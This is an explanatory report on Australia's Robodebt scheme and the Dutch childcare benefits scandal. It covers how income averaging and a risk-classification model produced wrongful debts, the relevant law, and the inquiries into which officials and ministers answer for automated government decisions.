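# Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal: who answers for automated government decisions

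## Two welfare schemes and the question of who decides

Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal are two of the best-known failures of automated government. In each, a rich democracy used software to look for overpaid or incorrect welfare claims and wrongly demanded money from very large numbers of people, many of them poor. Both led to apologies, inquiries and compensation, and people now often cite them when debating how much official decision-making to automate.

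Robodebt was an Australian debt recovery scheme run by the Department of Human Services (now Services Australia) from about July 2015 to November 2019. Its software spread a person's yearly income evenly over fortnights (income averaging) and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. The unlawful debts came to at least A$1.763 billion, asserted against about 433,000 people, according to Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment approving a second settlement with the victims. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. It later cut the affected debts to zero, and Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised in June 2020, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a summary by APRA, Australia's prudential regulator.

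The Dutch scandal concerns a childcare benefit that the tax authority pays in advance and settles afterwards. From 2011 the government enforced the benefit's rules increasingly harshly, and in 2013 the authority added a risk classification model that scored applications by their estimated chance of being incorrect. Officials treated parents who had made small administrative mistakes, or none, as fraudsters. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the affair became public in 2018 and that the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. According to the finance ministry's progress report (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen*, 2026), the compensation programme had recognised 43,753 of the 69,577 parents who applied as harmed by the end of 2025.

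The two totals measure different things. Australia's counts people who received an unlawful demand, while the Dutch one counts parents whom the state has agreed to compensate, whatever part the software played in their case. Even Amnesty, whose report is about the model, calls it a small though important part of the affair. The Dutch total is also disputed. The newspaper NRC reported in 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible, rejected that account as incorrect and incomplete in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament. She also ruled out reassessing the cases, which she said would be the only way to identify those parents.

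### A fixed rule and a ranking

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make, or largely determine, an official decision about a person. The term covers plain arithmetic as well as machine learning. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate committee, lists some of the ways software can be used in a decision: a computer may make the decision, make an interim assessment, recommend an outcome to an official, guide the official through the facts and the law, or automate part of the fact-finding.

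Robodebt applied a fixed rule. If a person's averaged income differed from their reported income, the department asked them to explain the difference. Without a sufficient explanation, it raised a debt of a specified amount. Nobody had to judge the individual case. The rule was the same for everyone and did not change in response to past cases, so a person could in principle have repeated the calculation by hand from their payslips.

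The Dutch model ranked people for checking. The tax authority built it by comparing past applications that had turned out correct with others that had not, and parts of it could adjust to new data without a programmer. Each application received points for whichever of several dozen risk factors it met. The authority automatically approved low-scoring applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant for review. An official decided what a parent owed, and only an official could label a parent a fraudster. But selection by the model did some harm on its own, because the authority immediately suspended the parent's payments.

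This difference affects who can notice a mistake. A lawyer can find a bad rule by reading it, and members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then reviewed welfare decisions, rejected income averaging in numerous cases while Robodebt was still running. A bad ranking is harder to catch because any single score may look plausible, and the pattern appears only across thousands of applications, which no parent sees. Campaigners do not always distinguish between the two. Amnesty International Australia has discussed Robodebt together with risk-profiling systems in Denmark, France and the Netherlands, although the averaging rule itself did not rank anyone by risk.

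The question of who decides also affects what a remedy would look like. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Raymond Sun, a lawyer, on the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. Sun reads it as saying in essence that there should have been "a human in the loop", meaning a person between the software's output and its effect, but the Dutch system had such a person.

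Neither system resembled today's general-purpose AI, which can read documents, write replies and work through problems its makers did not foresee. Sun notes that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. The Dutch model did use machine learning, but it only produced a number. Terry Carney, in a chapter of Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023), borrows from the scholar Paul Henman a scale on which risk rises as software moves from recognising patterns to sorting people into categories to making predictions about them. Robodebt fits this scale poorly, because very simple arithmetic was enough to impose unlawful debts on several hundred thousand people.

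### What it means to answer for a decision

Critics of these schemes often say that a human should be responsible, which can mean several things. Here, the human responsibility norm means the expectation that an identifiable official or minister can change and explain a public decision, and faces consequences when it is wrong.

The power to change a decision includes override, an official's power to replace a system's output with a different decision in an individual case. The scope for override varies considerably. Carney, in Bednarz and Zalnieriute, compares tools that predict which jobseekers will stay unemployed for a long time. Australia's tool leaves caseworkers little scope to depart from the band it first assigns, whereas caseworkers in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia keep ultimate control and use the prediction as an aid. In Ontario, welfare software displaced caseworkers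 as the legal decision-makers, and they used complicated work-arounds to regain some discretion.

In both scandals the government failed to explain its decisions to the people affected, though for different reasons. The automated Robodebt letters gave no basis for the debt, as UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out, so recipients could not tell whether it was wrong. The department had a simple explanation but did not give it. Carney contrasts this with a Swedish student welfare programme, where case officers explained discrepancies and offered an immediate chance to correct them. In the Netherlands, the civil servant who reviewed a high-scoring application received no information about why the score was high. The official could change the outcome but could not tell a parent why the system had picked out the application.

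When people ask who answers for a decision, they most often mean who is liable to face consequences, which come in four kinds. Political accountability runs through parliament and elections. Under the convention of ministerial responsibility, ministers answer to parliament for their departments and in the strongest case resign, whether or not they personally did anything wrong. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government stated that "ministers of the former government bear ultimate responsibility" for Robodebt. This concession carried little political risk, since the governing party had already beaten those ministers at an election.

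Employers enforce disciplinary accountability and can reprimand, demote or dismiss staff, but these sanctions don't reach people who have already left. The Royal Commission recommended amending Australia's Public Service Act to allow disciplinary declarations against former employees and former agency heads.

Civil accountability means that a court can order payment, usually from the state in cases like these. A civil claim can still concern the conduct of individuals. The Robodebt claimants began with unjust enrichment and negligence, and in 2026 Beach let them add misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that depends on whether officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to it. The parties settled that claim without a trial, and the compensation comes from public funds. Criminal accountability is the most personal of the four and the hardest to establish,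 because a prosecutor must prove that a particular person committed a particular offence, which is usually difficult when many people had a part in the policy.

The power to override a decision and accountability for it are separate parts of the norm, and a person may have one without the other. A minister may resign over thousands of decisions that she never saw and could not have changed individually, while a caseworker may have full power to override decisions and never face a penalty for not using it.

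### The claim and where to test it

Some people expect humans to keep making political decisions however capable machines become. Their argument concerns blame more than competence. They argue that citizens want someone they can question, vote out, dismiss or sue, and that better software will not change their minds because they cannot do any of these things to a computer program. They cite Robodebt and the Dutch scandal as evidence. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), for example, invoked Robodebt to argue against automated systems in which, by its account, a human does not make the final decision even after a review.

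The scandals may not support so strong a conclusion. Both systems produced bad decisions, and anger at a false debt is little evidence of how people would react to a correct and lawful one from a machine. Carney argues that automation itself was not the problem, because software had long helped Australia's welfare agency and had protected against some of the worse errors as the agency shed experienced staff. Nataliya Ilyushina, an academic quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, similarly blames human misjudgement about what the machine could do. In the Dutch case, humans did much of the harm directly, through harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and the refusal to explain decisions, all of which Amnesty International lists among the causes. Someone could conclude from that record that there should be less human discretion.

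Requiring someone to answer for a decision also does not require that a human make it. A minister can answer for a program's output much as she answers for the work of an official she has never met. In its two recommendations specifically on automation, the Royal Commission asked the government to consider creating a consistent legal framework, with a clear path to review, plain-language notices and published business rules, and establishing a body to monitor and audit the systems. Neither recommendation calls for a person to make each decision. Carney does report an argument for leaving sensitive case management to people, which is that software cannot bridge an "empathy gap" with vulnerable clients. But that argument is about capability and weakens if the software improves, while the claim under test is supposed to hold even then.

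It also extends beyond welfare to much larger decisions, such as setting a budget or going to war. The two scandals are direct evidence only about decisions on individual benefits, though perhaps a public that insists on a human making those would insist even more on a human making the larger ones.

If the backlash strengthened the norm, the change should show in four places. The first and most direct is sanctions on ministers or officials, such as the loss of office, employment, money or liberty, over what the systems did. The second is law, where a stronger norm would appear as new duties to explain automated decisions, to let a person change them, or to name someone who answers for them. The third is the design of later systems, which is probably a harder test than the first two because a government can easily enact a principle and then not pay for the staff needed to apply it. Those systems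 would need meaningful human involvement, which means review by a person with the authority, information and time to reach a different result, rather than routine approval. The fourth is the attitudes of officials and the public. For the strong form of the claim to hold, people would have to prefer an answerable human even when they believe the machine decides at least as well, and officials would have to be willing to depart from its output.

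### The law before the backlash

Both countries already had rules on computers and official decisions. Australia's rules attribute a program's decisions to a person. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the secretary of the department may arrange to use computer programs, under the secretary's control, for any purpose for which the secretary may make decisions under social security law. The Act treats a decision made by such a program as the secretary's own. Other Australian statutes contain similar provisions.

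A provision like section 6A solves a legal problem by treating a program's decision as the secretary's. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a majority of the Full Federal Court held that a decision ordinarily involves a mental process of reaching a conclusion, and that a letter a tax officer had generated from a template without such a process was not a decision. The provision ensures that a person has a decision to challenge and an office-holder to challenge over it. It does not require the secretary to have seen the case or to be able to explain it. Nor does it allow a program to raise a debt that the secretary could not lawfully raise by hand.

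Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. The third exception matters most to governments because it lets a parliament authorise fully automated decisions and set the safeguards itself.

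Much therefore depends on the word "solely". A Dutch official reviewed the high-scoring applications before labelling anyone a fraudster, so on a literal reading the label falls outside Article 22. It is less clear whether the immediate suspension of payments does too. European data protection authorities have tried to close the gap with guidance that token involvement does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An official who cannot see why a score is high would struggle to meet that standard. The rule was not a response to the scandal. The EU's 1995 data protection directive contained a similar right, and Dutch law had included a version of it for over a decade when the tax authority adopted its model in 2013.

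## How Robodebt calculated debts

Robodebt grew out of a check the Department of Human Services had run since 2004. Each year the department compared the pay employers had reported to the Australian Taxation Office with the earnings people had declared while on benefits. According to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the comparison found about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. The department had the resources to investigate only about 20,000 of them and chose those with the highest risk of an incorrect declaration.

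As acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn was responsible for investigating complaints about federal agencies. He judged the scheme's debts accurate given the information the department had. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later rejected that judgment, but its description of the procedure largely matches his.

Before 2015 a compliance officer handled each of the 20,000 cases. The officer contacted the recipient where necessary and could send a legal notice requiring payslips. If that did not settle the matter, the officer used the department's statutory powers to get payroll records from the employer, then entered each fortnight's pay into a program to calculate whether a debt existed. Departmental guidelines allowed an officer to spread annual earnings evenly only "if every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted".

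All this took staff time, and the department wanted to review far more cases, about 783,000 in the 2016–17 financial year. It planned to stop asking employers for records and to have recipients enter their own earnings. Software would send the letters and do much of the calculation.

The department introduced the change in stages. From July 2015, officers worked through 100,000 discrepancies by hand under the new approach. They no longer contacted employers, and if a recipient gave no answer or an incomplete one, they averaged the tax office figure themselves. The department tried the online system on about 1,000 people from July 2016 and released it fully that September, when it began sending 20,000 letters a week. Routine averaging therefore began a year before full automation. The officers' involvement did not cure the legal fault, but Glenn noted one advantage, which was that everyone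 who responded in that period spoke to an officer who could listen to an explanation and use some judgement.

### From a tax record to a debt notice

To find people's tax records, the department sent the tax office a file of names, birth dates and past addresses. The tax office returned the income that employers had reported for each person it could match. The department's software then cleaned the data and ignored trivial differences, such as a missing "Pty Ltd" in a company's name. But the Royal Commission found that the system had counted some earnings twice because it failed to match employers' names.

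Tyson Fawcett, the tax office's director of data management, accepted the word "passive" for its role when he gave evidence to the Royal Commission, according to The New Daily's *ATO passive in providing robodebt data* (2022). He said he was essentially unaware of how the department used the data until the media began reporting the problems. The Royal Commission also questioned whether the data exchange was lawful, according to King's *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges* (2023).

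The two records could differ even when a person had reported their income correctly and been paid the right amount. The tax record covered everything they earned in the year, whereas the welfare record covered only what they earned while on benefits. The totals would therefore differ greatly for someone who worked until December and claimed benefits from January.

When the software found a discrepancy, it sent a letter to the person's online government account or last known address. The person had 21 days to go online and "confirm" their income. Until January 2017 the letter gave no telephone number for the compliance team. The Royal Commission found that the employees who set up the system left the number out deliberately, to force people to respond online. Many people never saw the letter, because the reviews went back to 2010–11 and they had since moved or stopped checking the account.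 Only about 40 per cent of people had made contact in the department's 2015 pilots, so the department had good reason to expect that most cases would go ahead without an explanation from the person.

People who responded could also be given a false debt. Glenn describes the case of Mr S, a casual security guard who said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. He confirmed the tax office's annual figure online because it was correct, but the screens had not made clear to him that the system would then average it. The department demanded A$3,777.43, then cut the debt to zero after he supplied more detail about his earnings.

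The software averaged a person's income if they did not respond to the letter and a reminder, accepted the tax office figure, or left some fortnights blank. It divided the pay from each employer evenly over the employment period the employer had reported. It then calculated the benefit the person should have received each fortnight on that averaged income, and treated anything paid above this as a debt. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. Officers still checked some cases, mainly those where the software would not accept the evidence a person had entered, but people who did not respond received debt notices without this check.

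The software could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which the department called a recovery fee. By law the fee applies when a person refuses or fails to provide information without a reasonable excuse and a debt results. In the manual process an officer was supposed to be satisfied that these conditions were met, although Glenn noted that the department had until recently added the fee by default to most debts. Under the online system the department charged the fee to people who had never received the letter and so had no chance to give an excuse. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone had considered the legal grounds for doing so.

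The department collected debts from current recipients by reducing their benefits. Former recipients had to arrange repayments, and if they did not, the department could pass the debt to a private collector or take their tax refund. Ms G, another person in Glenn's report, learned of a A$2,914.20 debt a few days before she gave birth. She emailed for an explanation in November 2016, and an officer tried once to reach her but failed. On 2 December the department automatically referred the debt to a collection agency because she had not arranged to pay. After she provided payslips, an officer recalculated the debt at A$610.07.

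In early 2017, after heavy public criticism, the department rewrote the letters, gave people 28 days from receipt to reply and began accepting bank statements through the online system. It also sent more of the complicated cases to officers and stopped adding the penalty automatically when a person had not been in contact. These changes probably spared some people a false debt, but the department kept averaging income. Services Australia lists two later versions of the program, called "Employment Income Confirmation" and "Check and Update Past Income".

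### A worked example

The rules in this example are simplified and are not the actual benefit rates. Suppose that a person on benefits may earn A$150 a fortnight without losing anything, and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. A student earns A$1,300 in each of 10 fortnights, then stops work and spends the remaining 16 fortnights of the year on benefits. She truthfully declares no earnings during those 16 fortnights. Her employer reports A$13,000 to the tax office and gives the whole financial year as her period of employment. The calculation then runs as follows:

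- Averaged income: 13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight.
- Apparent overpayment: (500 − 150) × 0.5 = A$175 a fortnight.
- Apparent debt: 175 × 16 = A$2,800.

The penalty would bring the demand to A$3,080. But the student earned nothing in any fortnight for which she received a benefit, so she owes nothing.

The false debt depends partly on the dates the employer reported. If the employer had reported the exact 10 fortnights she worked, the software would have assigned all her pay to those fortnights and found no overpayment. But employers did not have to specify a period shorter than the financial year. Deanna Amato, whose test case led the government to concede that the debts were unlawful, was in much the same position as this student. She told the Royal Commission, in evidence quoted in The Conversation, that she had worked full-time for the first six months of the year and then stopped to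 study, but that the department had averaged her pay over all twelve.

Averaging can also produce a figure that is too low. Under the same simplified rules, a person might be on benefits all year, earn A$300 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and declare none of it. The correct overpayment is A$75 for each working fortnight, or A$975 in total. But the person's average income is A$150 a fortnight, all of it exempt, so the calculation finds no debt. Glenn accepted that averaging had favoured some people and overcharged others. When he asked whether the department had modelled how many debts would be too high and how many too low, it said it had not.

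Glenn took some comfort from the fact that about 20 per cent of the people who received a letter owed nothing once they had explained the discrepancy, much the same as under the manual process. This is weak evidence that the new debts were as reliable as the old ones, because the 20 per cent does not include false debts against people who never replied. In those cases the software raised a debt, whereas an officer would previously have looked for payroll records.

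### Why an average could not prove a debt

Under the Social Security Act 1991, entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. This rule is meant to support people when they need it, including those who earn well in one part of the year and nothing in another. To reclaim a payment, the department had to be satisfied that it had overpaid the person in particular fortnights. Joel Townsend, the director of Monash Law Clinics, explains in LSJ, a journal for lawyers, that an annual total cannot establish this. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Royal Commission objected that the system made too little allowance for people who had earned less than one twenty-sixth of their yearly pay, or nothing, in a fortnight on benefits.

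Officials can still use an average if other evidence shows that the person earned the same amount every fortnight and that the employer's dates are exact, because the average is then what the person earned. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, allowed for that case when he advised against the scheme in September 2019. Robodebt used averages without that evidence, although government lawyers had raised the problem in 2014, before the scheme began.

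Robodebt also reversed the burden of proof. Previously, if someone could not supply evidence to explain a discrepancy, the department looked for it itself. Under Robodebt, it treated the missing evidence as a reason to raise the debt. Asking people to explain a discrepancy is fairly ordinary, and Glenn thought it entirely reasonable. The letters told people that they "need" to respond, but did not rely on the department's formal powers to require information. The Royal Commission found that officials had apparently not considered their legal basis for asking.

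Recipients were poorly placed to prove what they had earned. They could not force employers to hand over records, and some of their employers had gone out of business. The department was asking about work done five or more years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months and the tax office asks people with simple tax affairs to keep records for two years. The Royal Commission also heard that some people did not want to approach a former employer because they had parted on bad terms or were embarrassed to reveal that they had been on benefits.

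Glenn's report describes the case of Ms H, who left a job in November 2010 and claimed benefits after moving away. The tax office data showed her working there for the whole financial year, and the department demanded A$5,874.53. The business had changed hands several times and she could not get payslips from it. By her account, an officer told her that without payslips and a certificate from the employer there was nothing she could do. The department had telephoned or written to the same employer in December 2010, confirmed the date she left, and kept a note of it on her file. It reduced the debt to zero in January 2017, after sending her to a debt collector.

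### How often earnings vary

Averaging would have done less damage if most people on benefits had steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, an income support expert at the Australian National University, examined whether they did for the Royal Commission, using government records from 2010–11 to 2018–19. The records covered five kinds of payment, whose recipients made up about 91 per cent of the people reviewed between 2016 and 2019.

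Very few recipients with earnings had a stable income over a financial year. Whiteford reported in The Conversation that the share was below 3 per cent for people on youth payments, around 5 per cent for those on Newstart (the main unemployment benefit at the time) or Austudy (a student payment), and between 5 and 10 per cent for those on parenting payments. Among people whose income varied, more than 90 per cent had periods when it differed from their average by over A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80 per cent had periods when it differed by over A$200.

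Many people also received benefits for only part of a year, as in the worked example. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of 2015–16, but nearly 1.2 million received it at some point during that year.

Whiteford's report gives his own views, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Publications* page. His data describe recipients in general rather than a sample of Robodebt debts, so they cannot show what share of the debts was false. But they are strong evidence that the assumption behind averaging was wrong for over 90 per cent of recipients who had earnings. The department could have found this out beforehand, since the figures came from the government's own records. Whiteford had warned publicly about averaging in 2017, and he recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that at the time he could hardly believe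 the department was doing it.

He also found that averaging worked against the government's own employment policy. Since 1980 parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work, for example by letting them keep more of their payments when they did. An annual average misrepresents earnings from such irregular work.

### The money promised and the money returned

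Official counts of the scheme's size differ somewhat. The Federal Court put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, while the Royal Commission reported A$1.751 billion in cancelled debts and A$746 million in refunds to about 381,000 people. The refunds are probably part of the A$1.751 billion, since that total is so close to the court's, so adding them would count them twice. The government that set up the inquiry gave a higher number of victims, more than 500,000, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

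The 2015 budget package that introduced Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. The cabinet proposal forecast gross savings of A$1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews covering the first three years of records, or roughly A$1,270 per review. That forecast depended on many discrepancies turning out to be debts. It also did not account for the fact that compliance officers had already reviewed about 20,000 of the most promising cases from each of those years, which the Royal Commission thought had probably yielded most of the recoverable money.

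The department's pilots could not have corrected the forecast, because staff had calculated debts from tax office data without checking with employers. Nearly 70 per cent of the pilot reviews produced a debt, with an average value of A$2,546. These figures showed how much the department could demand by this method rather than how much people owed.

Automation did not produce the expected savings. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary and labour-hire staff to deal with enquiries. Some debts were probably not worth pursuing. Glenn describes a Mr J, whose debt was A$92.28. He spent more than an hour and a half on three calls to the department and then visited a service centre, but staff could not explain how they had calculated the debt. The department dropped it once he reported his earnings. The Royal Commission found that nobody knows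 how many debts cost more to recover than they brought in.

The government never achieved the savings it had promised, and it had to return the A$746 million. It also paid for running the scheme, consultants to try to repair it, several inquiries and a class action settlement.

### The effects on recipients and staff

The online system went into full release in September 2016, so many debt notices arrived shortly before Christmas. The Royal Commission found that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals". It described families who were already struggling financially, and people who learned of a debt only when a collector contacted them. People who could prove they owed nothing still had to spend a lot of time doing so, often under considerable stress. Others probably paid money they did not owe because they could not find the records or could not face the dispute.

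Glenn described the case of Ms C, who had studied and worked for several casual employers in 2013. In December 2016 a debt collector demanded A$4,386.09 from her, and she agreed to pay A$500 at once and then A$80 a week. In January 2017 she wrote to the Minister for Social Services that she had lost her job because of the stress and was having suicidal thoughts. Less than two weeks later an officer recalculated the debt at A$507.55. The department offered her a referral to a social worker, which she eventually declined, and it apparently did not record her email as a complaint.

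The Royal Commission also noted that the press coverage of December 2016 and January 2017 included an account of a young man's suicide.

The department had meant to keep vulnerable people out of the fully automated process. It relied on markers in their files for conditions such as psychiatric illness and homelessness, and offered people who had one help from staff. But it had designed the markers to judge whether jobseekers could meet their obligations to look for work, so a person who fell ill after leaving benefits might not have one. Ms C had no marker. In 2023, the Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia stop markers from expiring automatically and speak to the person before removing one.

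Staff suffered from the scheme too. Compliance officers struggled with a system that sometimes deleted income details people had already declared. Call-centre workers had to answer distressed callers without enough training to explain the debts, and had instructions in the files to send people back to their online accounts. Ms C said she had cried and screamed during her calls to the department. The Royal Commission recommended more social workers to support both staff and recipients, and genuine consultation with frontline workers when the agency designs new programs.

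## Who answered for Robodebt

The Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for social security policy and legislation. Each department had its own minister, lawyers and secretary (the official in charge). Much of the later argument about blame concerns what officials in one department told officials in the other.

The idea came from the compliance branch of Human Services, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In early 2014 Jason Ryman, a director there, asked his team for ways to modernise their work. By March they had proposed applying tax office data to a person's record unless that person contacted the department to discuss it. In June Ryman wrote that the law did not prevent this, because one section of the Social Security Act allowed averaging. He thought only departmental policy made averaging a last resort,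 and that the government's campaign against red tape might help change that policy.

That year a Human Services lawyer worried about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. Ryman replied to colleagues that this would seem to defeat the purpose. In November a project officer applied averaging to a set of cases from 2010–11 and found an apparent overpayment in 94 per cent of them. Another official later recalled a consensus that reviews and appeals would deal with inaccurate debts, which left recipients to find the errors.

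The most important warning came from Social Services, whose lawyers advised in 2014 that using averaging to work out entitlement might not be consistent with the legislation. The department told Human Services that the plan would need a change in the law.

### What the Cabinet committee approved

In February 2015, Human Services sent the proposal to Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, in a briefing called an executive minute. The officials who wrote the briefing acknowledged that the proposal would require new legislation. On 20 February, Morrison authorised them to develop the proposal further with his department.

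A week later, according to the NACC, Mark Withnell misled two Social Services officials, Murray Kimber and Paul McBride. Withnell, the general manager at Human Services responsible for the proposal, told them that the revised version would not involve averaging. He also deleted the reference to averaging from the draft Cabinet document and added a statement that the department would not change how it assessed income.

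The Expenditure Review Committee, the group of Cabinet ministers that settles the budget, approved the proposal on 25 March 2015. The document it was given did not mention averaging or the legal advice, and indicated that no legislation was needed. The Royal Commission considered these omissions "apt to mislead" Cabinet.

The NACC gave a different account of the officials, concluding that Kimber and McBride had realised by 25 March that the scheme would use averaging. It found that they had also come to accept the Human Services argument that this was no different in principle from what compliance officers had long done as a last resort. It reasoned that the Department of Finance must also have understood that the scheme would use averaging, because nothing else could have produced the projected savings. If that is right, Withnell's deception had largely lost its effect by the time of the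 decision, and the more serious failure was that officials had persuaded themselves to abandon a correct legal view. The NACC thought it very likely that competent independent legal advice would have stopped the scheme at this point, at least until parliament changed the law.

### How officials misled the Ombudsman

The Ombudsman's inquiry of early 2017 was a good chance to stop the scheme. Serena Wilson, the deputy secretary at Social Services responsible for social security, knew of the 2014 advice. In early 2015, Human Services assured her that the scheme would not use averaging, and she believed it. She later learned that it did, and the NACC found that colleagues eventually persuaded her that no new legislation was needed.

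In February 2017 the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice it had on averaging. The department's reply of 23 February left out the 2014 advice. After a second request, it sent the advice on 1 March, together with a 2017 opinion. It claimed that Human Services had changed its plan in response to the department's concerns, so the 2014 lawyers had been considering a different proposal, and that legislation was no longer necessary. The NACC found that Wilson knew each of these claims was misleading. The Royal Commission found that the 2017 opinion was wrong and that the lawyer who gave it had been under pressure.

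Glenn's report followed in April. The NACC summarises it as a finding that the scheme complied with legislation and policy, and the department carried on with the scheme. An ombudsman depends heavily on agencies to disclose what they know, so the deception meant that an investigation that could have checked the scheme supported it instead.

Human Services had hired PwC, a consultancy, to examine what had gone wrong. PwC gave the minister a critical slide presentation but never delivered its final report, although the department paid the contract in full. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the secretary of Human Services, had told PwC not to provide the report, so as to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it more likely that Malisa Golightly, one of her deputies, gave the instruction without involving Campbell. It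 thought the probable motive was fear that the report would leak or that someone would obtain it under freedom of information law. The slides carried less risk because they were confidential Cabinet material. Golightly had died before either inquiry began, so she could not give her account.

### Tribunal rulings and the Amato case

Some people challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won. Terry Carney, whose later work on automation is mentioned above, was then a member of the tribunal. From March 2017 he ruled in several cases that averaged income could not establish a debt, and other members reached similar conclusions. The department did not appeal against these rulings or apply them to anyone else.

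The department could do this because the tribunal's first level heard welfare cases in private, did not normally publish its decisions, and could settle only the case before it. When the department lost, it could recalculate that person's debt and continue to average everyone else's income. An appeal would have risked a public ruling and eventually a court judgment that the department had to follow. The government did not renew Carney's appointment when it ended in September 2017, though his rulings may not have been the reason.

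Tribunal members could override a debt after looking at the facts, which is the power that critics of automation often ask for. This helped the people who appealed, but most people did not appeal, and the rule that produced the debts stayed the same.

In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid brought two test cases in the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton began the first in February. The department then recalculated her debt as zero and argued that there was nothing left to decide. Ending Deanna Amato's case this way was harder because the department had taken her tax refund of about A$1,700 towards an alleged debt of about A$2,750. Even after a recalculation, she could still claim interest on the money.

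On 19 November, after the Solicitor-General's advice in September, the government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts. Eight days later the court made orders that both sides had agreed to, declaring Amato's debt invalid because the department had no evidence that could show she owed it. Because the government conceded without a trial, no official had to explain in court who had known about the legal problem, or since when.

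A class action led by Katherine Prygodicz, who had twice received demands over a debt of more than A$14,000, ended similarly. The parties settled in November 2020, and Justice Bernard Murphy approved the agreement on 11 June 2021. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the Commonwealth agreed to pay A$112 million including legal costs, to stop pursuing the invalid debts, and to accept declarations that some of its decisions were invalid. The payments to victims were interest on money the government had wrongly held, not damages for distress. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* values this settlement at A$1.8 billion, which probably includes the cancelled and refunded debts.

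Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" and thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they had actually known it was unlawful, and said a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. That was a fair reading of the material he had, but the evidence about the Ombudsman came out later.

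### What the Royal Commission found

Labor won the May 2022 election and set up the Royal Commission that August. Holmes could compel people to give evidence and hand over documents, but she could not convict anyone, dismiss anyone or award damages. By its own count, the Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and received more than 958,000 documents from the Commonwealth. Its July 2023 report was over 990 pages long and made 57 recommendations.

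The government counts 56 recommendations and accepted all of them at least in principle, according to Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*. That count leaves out Holmes's closing proposal, which the government rejected, to end the blanket exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information law. The department had been comfortable with PwC's slides because of that exemption.

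Holmes described the affair as one of "venality, incompetence and cowardice", as Lewis and Jones, in *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*, reported. She criticised four former ministers in particular:

- Morrison took the proposal to Cabinet without finding out why his department had apparently dropped its view that legislation was necessary.
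- Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services in early 2017, abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Tudge rejected this finding.
- Christian Porter, the Minister for Social Services at that time, had no adequate basis for being satisfied that the scheme was lawful.
- Stuart Robert, the minister in charge when the scheme ended, publicly cited figures on the accuracy of the debts that he knew could not be right. He told the inquiry that Cabinet solidarity obliged him to defend the policy despite his doubts. Holmes replied that it did not oblige a minister to make false statements.

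Holmes was especially critical of Campbell among the officials. She found that Campbell knew the Cabinet document was misleading and stayed silent, and that Campbell later did nothing of substance when she received information about the scheme being unlawful.

No minister resigned over Robodebt, whereas the Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. By the time Holmes reported, none of the four still held ministerial office. Porter had left parliament at the 2022 election. Tudge and Robert resigned their seats in 2023, before the report, and neither gave Robodebt as the reason. Morrison stayed in parliament until February 2024 and in June 2025 became a Companion of the Order of Australia, one of the country's highest civilian honours. Voters had removed the government in 2022, but they were weighing many issues, and the Royal Commission had not yet heard any evidence.

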